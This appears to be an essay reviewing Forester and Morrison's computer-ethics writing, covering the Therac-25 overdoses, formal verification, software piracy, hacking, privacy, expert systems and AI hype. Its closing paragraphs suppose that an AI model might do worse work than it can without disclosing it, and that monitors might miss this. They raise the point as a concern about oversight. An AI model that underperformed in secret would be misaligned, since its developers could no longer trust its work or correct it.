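Testing failed badly in the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada. Forester said that it had killed at least two people. Leveson noted in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so Forester and Morrison had little evidence to work from in 1990. Leveson and Turner (1993) gave the fullest account in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which lists six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdose or related complications.

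The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray setting needed a beam about 100 times stronger, and a turntable had to move a target and a filter into the beam's path. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, saw her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register a correction made within that time. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so she pressed the key to proceed. Her patient, who was due 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000, and died five months later.

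The manufacturer's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the malfunction and could not. After a second overdose three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced it with the operator's help, once he had practised typing fast enough. An overdose in Yakima, Washington, in 1987 had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator happened to press a button at one of those moments.

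Ordinary tests would probably have missed both faults, as Forester and Morrison would expect. But the company had not tried very hard to prevent faults. One person wrote the software, with little documentation. A manager said that the company had tested it for 2,700 hours, but when users questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's safety analysis left out programming errors. The accidents are therefore weak evidence of how reliable carefully written software can be.

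An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it, because the students edited the settings in odd ways. Nobody was hurt, since independent circuits stopped the beam from coming on. The manufacturer chose not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The same programming fault was therefore lethal in the Therac-25 but only a nuisance in the Therac-20, which is a problem for an argument that goes directly from unreliable software to a ban.

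### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once. For example, it can show that doubling any whole number gives an even number, without testing each one. Formal verification applies this idea to programs. Engineers state exactly what a program should do, then prove that the code does it, usually with a second program that checks each step.

In 1990 Forester and Morrison could fairly call such methods inadequate, because they worked only for small programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. By 2025 and 2026 engineers were using proved code widely in encryption and cloud computing, and AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs, which removed much of the labour that had kept the method rare. Most life-critical software still has no complete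 proof. But the article's "as yet" allowed for a better remedy, and if a proof can show that a program does what its designers specified, software is not inherently unreliable.

However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and it usually assumes that the hardware works. Leveson and Turner thought that coding errors caused few computer-related accidents and that most came from faulty requirements, such as a situation the designers had not considered. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software was doing what Boeing had specified, so a proof that the code matched the specification would not have prevented the crashes.

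### Computers and their alternatives

Even if nobody can measure how reliable a program is, banning it makes sense only if people would be safer without it. Regulators had to weigh this in February 1987, when the US Food and Drug Administration asked for an end to routine treatment with the Therac-25. The agency still allowed doctors to treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk. The manufacturer then added hardware that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing. Leveson and Turner called the idea of giving up software in such systems "overly pessimistic".

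The largest comparison comes from airliners, where the evidence looked poor when Forester and Morrison published their article. The A320, the first airliner with fully digital fly-by-wire controls, had entered service in 1988, and two had already crashed, killing 95 people. Investigators mainly blamed the crews, though some critics suspected the computers. The A320 family has since flown more than 300 million hours. By Airbus's count, fly-by-wire airliners have a much lower rate of fatal accidents than the generation before them, partly because the computers normally stop pilots from stalling. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, and newer airliners also benefit from better warning systems and training, so the computers do not explain the whole difference. Still, nobody can test a pilot in every possible situation either, and a ban in 1990 would more likely have increased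 deaths than reduced them.

The record is still too short to establish that the aircraft meet the regulators' target. Even if no computer failure had contributed to a death in 300 million hours, the rule used above would establish only that such failures occur less than once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the rate the target allows. Even that inference is weakened because the software has been updated since 1988.

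Forester and Morrison's conclusion holds up as a narrower rule, which Leveson and Turner also recommended: software should never have sole responsibility for safety. Designers of a radiation machine can follow this rule cheaply by adding a circuit that cuts the beam. It is harder to follow in an aircraft such as the X-29, an experimental jet that Shooman mentions. The X-29 was so unstable that no pilot could control it without its flight-control computers, so its designers gave each of the three digital computers an analog backup that could take over if the digital computers failed. Forester and Morrison's objection still largely holds for an unstable aircraft without such a backup, because everyone aboard depends on software whose reliability no practical amount of testing can establish.

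## Computer Ethics and its doubts about artificial intelligence

A month after the *Futures* article, Forester and Morrison published a textbook, *Computer Ethics: Cautionary Tales and Ethical Dilemmas in Computing* (1990). Its eight subjects were unreliable computers, the computerised society in general, computer crime, software theft, hacking and viruses, privacy, artificial intelligence, and work. Blackwell intended the book for courses in university computer science departments, and MIT Press published it in America the same year.

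*The history of digital ethics* (2025) describes the 1980s and 1990s as years of effort to show that computer ethics existed, or ought to. The philosopher Terrell Bynum recounts in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that the field's founders disagreed about what it was. Walter Maner, who taught some of the first courses, thought computers created some wholly new moral problems. Deborah Johnson, who wrote the first textbook in 1985, thought they created new versions of old problems. James Moor attributed the difficulty to "policy vacuums", which arise when computers let people do things that nobody has yet made rules for.

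Forester and Morrison spent less time on such definitions and more on collecting incidents. Mitcham (1995), in *Computers, Information and Ethics*, called their book "a fast-paced read" and referred readers who wanted more to an article of computing "war stories". He considered Johnson's the best general textbook. Johnson herself endorsed Forester and Morrison's *Computer Ethics, Second Edition*, recommending it to teachers for "recounting incident after incident in which things go wrong".

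That edition came out in December 1993, dated 1994, and ran to 347 pages, up from 193. MIT Press advertised an entirely rewritten first chapter and ten hypothetical scenarios for group discussion. In the new chapter, Forester and Morrison covered ethical theory and the duties of computer professionals and their teachers. They also reprinted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, and a summary of its 1991 model curriculum. Lecturers had a practical reason to want such material because, according to *Role-Playing Computer Ethics*, the ACM and its sister body for engineers began accrediting computer science degrees in 1991 and required some teaching on social and ethical issues.

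### The virus that wipes the disk

Each chapter of the first edition ends with a hypothetical case and a set of questions. In the case on software theft, a producer protects its program with a virus that wipes the disk of anyone who copies it.

The penalty is out of all proportion, even if copying is theft, as the producer can argue. A small firm that copies a £200 program might lose accounts that took a year to compile. The virus would also harm innocent people, although the producer can argue that honest customers have nothing to fear. American law had allowed the owner of a program to make a backup copy since 1980, and an employer could lose a disk because of something one clerk did in a lunch hour. The virus is also software, so it may have faults and go off when nobody has copied anything.

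A warning on the box will put off most copiers, so the virus will destroy few disks, whereas a secret virus deters nobody until it has done some damage. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would at least prefer that the producer give a warning. A follower of Kant would ask whether the producer could accept a general rule that lets anyone with a grievance destroy the other side's property, and would probably reject the virus with or without a warning.

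Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force from August 1990, made it a crime to alter the contents of a computer without authority. In a milder case in 2005, Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed hidden copy-protection software on customers' computers. The software left the machines open to attack, and the company had to recall the discs.

### Copying, hacking and privacy

The fullest contemporary criticism came from Jim Thomas, an American sociologist, in *Review of Computer Ethics*. Thomas co-edited a newsletter on the "computer underground" of hackers and software pirates, so he had first-hand knowledge of about a third of the book's subject matter. He praised the book's "impressive wealth of data", said it read like a novel, and thought that even its weaker chapters would start good arguments in class. He also found it slightly misnamed, since much of it concerned social risks rather than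 ethics.

The disk-wiping case did not satisfy Thomas, because it concerns what an owner may do to a copier rather than the prior question of whether the copier has done anything wrong. He thought nearly everyone, pirates included, would condemn reselling copied programs. He wanted discussion of harder cases, such as people who try a program before buying it, or who copy one they would never have bought and so make it better known.

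This objection also applies to Forester's speech in Zurich, where he repeated an industry estimate that copying cost American producers $10–12 billion a year. Such estimates usually treat each copy as a lost sale. But if 100 people copy a $500 program and only ten of them would have paid for it, the producer has lost $5,000, not $50,000. Forester also predicted that unless someone curbed copying, software production would fall sharply and prices would keep rising. Copying continued, and the industry grew many times larger. Much software is now free, some of it because its authors invite people to copy it. Forester thought the law was nearly useless against copying and put his hopes in people's consciences. Producers have since relied more on subscriptions and on checking licences over the internet.

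Thomas found the chapter on hacking the most troublesome. It cites studies that attribute "severe social inadequacy" to many hackers, and in his view it neglects the challenge, excitement and satisfaction of learning that hackers usually give as their reasons. He also objected to discussing hackers together with virus writers, because hackers need working networks and have more to lose from viruses than most users do. In Zurich, Forester acknowledged that some hackers liked the challenge. But very few hackers resembled his main example, a group of West Germans who sold American military secrets to the KGB to pay for drugs, one of whom was later found burned to death in a forest.

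But Thomas overstated his case when he wrote that hackers opposed the spreading of viruses as vehemently as the police did. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student with no evident wish to do harm, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. It is more useful to distinguish looking around a system from damaging it, and Thomas credited *Computer Ethics* with asking whether the law should treat the two alike. Many companies now pay outsiders to break into their systems and report what they find.

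Forester's concerns about privacy have held up better. He took from the journalist David Burnham the idea of "transactional data", the records that people leave when they telephone, pay for something or book a flight. Each record reveals little, but together they show who someone's friends are, what they buy and where they go. He added that such databases were often inaccurate, that unauthorised people got into them, and that the law had been slow to respond. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect only in 2018. The second edition has a section on America's National Security Agency. Twenty years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency had been collecting the records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and durations.

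### What cautionary tales can prove

A book that collects computer failures can't show how often computers fail, because newspapers report the ones that break down and ignore the ones that work. A hundred serious failures would mean that one in ten systems had failed if companies were running 1,000 comparable systems, but only one in 10,000 if they were running a million.

Press reports also tend to make claims before the facts are established. Horten (2007), in *Forester,T and Morrison,P. (1994) Computer Ethics*, notes that the second edition cites her article "London Ambulance Tangled in Deaths Row" (*The Australian*, 3 November 1992). London's ambulance service had introduced a computerised dispatch system a week earlier, and it had broken down almost at once. Newspapers carried claims that 20 or more people had died as a result. The official inquiry severely criticised the system and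 its managers but reported no case in which a coroner had blamed a death on a late ambulance.

Forester and Morrison could make three replies. First, the bias may run in the opposite direction, because a bank that has lost money to a thief would often rather keep quiet. They raised this possibility in their chapter on computer crime, in a section on whether reported crime is "the tip of an iceberg". Second, a single case can show that something is possible. In 1986 an employee who had lost his job at *Encyclopaedia Britannica* replaced references to Jesus Christ with references to Allah in the text of a new edition. An editor who hears the story learns to cancel the passwords of people who leave, without needing to know how often such things happen. Third, a teacher can use a case to raise a moral question, such as whether a disk-wiping virus would be fair, without claiming that the case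 is typical.

These replies cover most of the book's uses, but not the general judgements Forester drew from the same material. He told his Zurich audience that computers were "on the whole less reliable" than electricity, television or the car. That is a claim about failure rates, which no number of anecdotes can establish. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* quotes an early essay by Moor, who thought limitations in a computer's decisions mattered less than how those decisions compared with the ones people would make. A collection of computer failures does not include the human decisions needed for that comparison.

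The book lasted reasonably well in the classroom. Swarthmore College's *Bibliography* for a student project lists it along with a book from 1999, and Bynum cites its chapter on work as a source on the stress and repetitive strain that computers can cause. Kocikowski, Górniak-Kocikowska and Bynum (2001) printed a translation of that chapter in *Wprowadzenie do etyki informatycznej*, an introduction that they presented as the first full account of the field in Polish. It is the longest piece in the collection. Kocikowski's summary of the chapter concentrates on its productivity figures. During the 1980s, productivity in American manufacturing rose by 4.1 per cent a year, or about 49 per cent over ten years, while productivity in office work rose by only 0.28 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over ten years.

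### Expert systems and the law

When the first edition appeared, most of the AI products companies could buy were expert systems. As *Computing in the Life Sciences* (2024) explains, an expert system has two parts: a knowledge base of facts and rules taken from human specialists, and an inference engine that applies them to each case. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe began at Stanford in 1972, advised doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the patient has a blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is fairly good evidence (0.7 out of a maximum of 1) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The program chained together several hundred such rules and could show a doctor which ones it had used.

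In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which came from the MYCIN program. The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of those by five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Despite these results, hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. The program could use only the knowledge in its rules, and people had to write each rule.

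Forester and Morrison devoted a section to the legal problems of expert systems, on which the law was unclear. In *Expert System Liability*, a post to an internet mailing list on AI, Cole (1987) predicted that after an accident the injured person's lawyer would sue everybody involved, because nobody clearly knew who was liable. Much depended on whether a program was a product or a service. The buyer of a defective product can often recover damages without showing that the maker was careless, but someone who receives bad professional advice normally has to prove negligence. A medical program sold by the thousand looks like a product, but it supplies advice, which a doctor then decides whether to follow.

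The doctor's presence made the problem manageable. Tebbutt (1989), in *Expert systems present a moral maze*, a column for British computer dealers, asked the more awkward question of when, if ever, an expert system should act on its own decisions, for example in response to a warning of incoming missiles. AI agents now act without a person approving each step, and the law has not adapted. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but has since withdrawn it, according to a 2026 article on AIhub.

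### Exaggerated claims

Forester and Morrison ended the AI chapter with a section called "The Limits of Hype". Swarthmore College's *Conclusion*, the last page of the student project, borrows that title and reports their view that claims about AI had been exaggerated from the start, more than in most fields. They wrote of a "wall of pro-AI propaganda". As examples, the student adds that in 1957 the economist Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and that in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT was quoted as promising a machine with the general intelligence of a human being in three to eight years.

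The charge was fair in 1990. Simon's ten-year forecast was still unfulfilled after thirty-three years, sales of the special computers that ran many expert systems had collapsed, and Japan's "fifth generation" project was heading for a quiet end in 1992. It is less certain that AI was worse than other fields, since forecasters of every kind had done badly in the surveys Forester later quoted in Zurich.

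His own most direct statement on AI comes from that address. He said some people were coming to think of themselves as computers and of computers as "intelligent" or "thinking", although the analogy between the conventional computer and the human brain had "long been discredited". Weizenbaum, whose essay Forester had reprinted in 1985, shared this worry. In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a crude program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was shocked when colleagues confided in it and some psychiatrists took it as a sign that automated therapy was near.

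Forester's remark is still correct as a statement about hardware. A conventional computer fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in order, while a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. But a computer can run a program that behaves unlike its own circuits. Researchers were already simulating networks loosely modelled on neurons in 1991, and today's AI descends from those networks. So we can infer very little about what a computer can be made to do from how its hardware differs from a brain.

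Later events have gone against the sceptics on that question. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, though later than Simon had predicted. AI has now proved major theorems that had long been open, and AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Forester and Morrison described the AI of their own time accurately enough, but the field's broken promises were poor evidence of what AI could eventually do.

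Forester and Morrison also asked whether AI is a proper goal at all, a question that does not depend on what machines can do. Weizenbaum had argued in 1976 that computers ought not to be given certain tasks, even if they can perform them. For example, someone who objects to an automated judge only because it would judge badly would have to drop the objection if it came to judge well, but someone who thinks a defendant is owed a hearing by another human being could still object.

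### Relying on what nobody understands

In Zurich, Forester said that computer systems were often so complex that they were "not always understood even by their creators". He meant computers in general, and his examples were large business systems that ran years late. People had at least written every line of those programs, so a patient engineer could in principle find out why one had gone wrong. This was easier still with an expert system, because the engineer could read its rules.

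Developers of current AI have a harder problem because they do not write the rules. They train a network on examples, automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and then have to investigate what it has learned. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but nobody can fully explain how a large one reaches its answers. Developers can also monitor what a model does, though a monitor may miss what its designers did not think to look for.

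Forester's warning therefore fits the AI of 2026 better than it fitted the payroll and banking software of 1991, but it needs qualifying. People rely on many things they do not understand, including other people's minds, and having some way to check the results usually makes this tolerable. For example, mathematicians do not have to know how an AI system found a proof written in a formal language, because a much simpler program can confirm that each step follows from the last.

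For most work, such as a legal opinion or a research plan, no simple program can confirm that the result is sound. A model could do worse work than it is capable of without disclosing it. Its developers might not notice, or might not find the cause even though they could inspect every number in the network.
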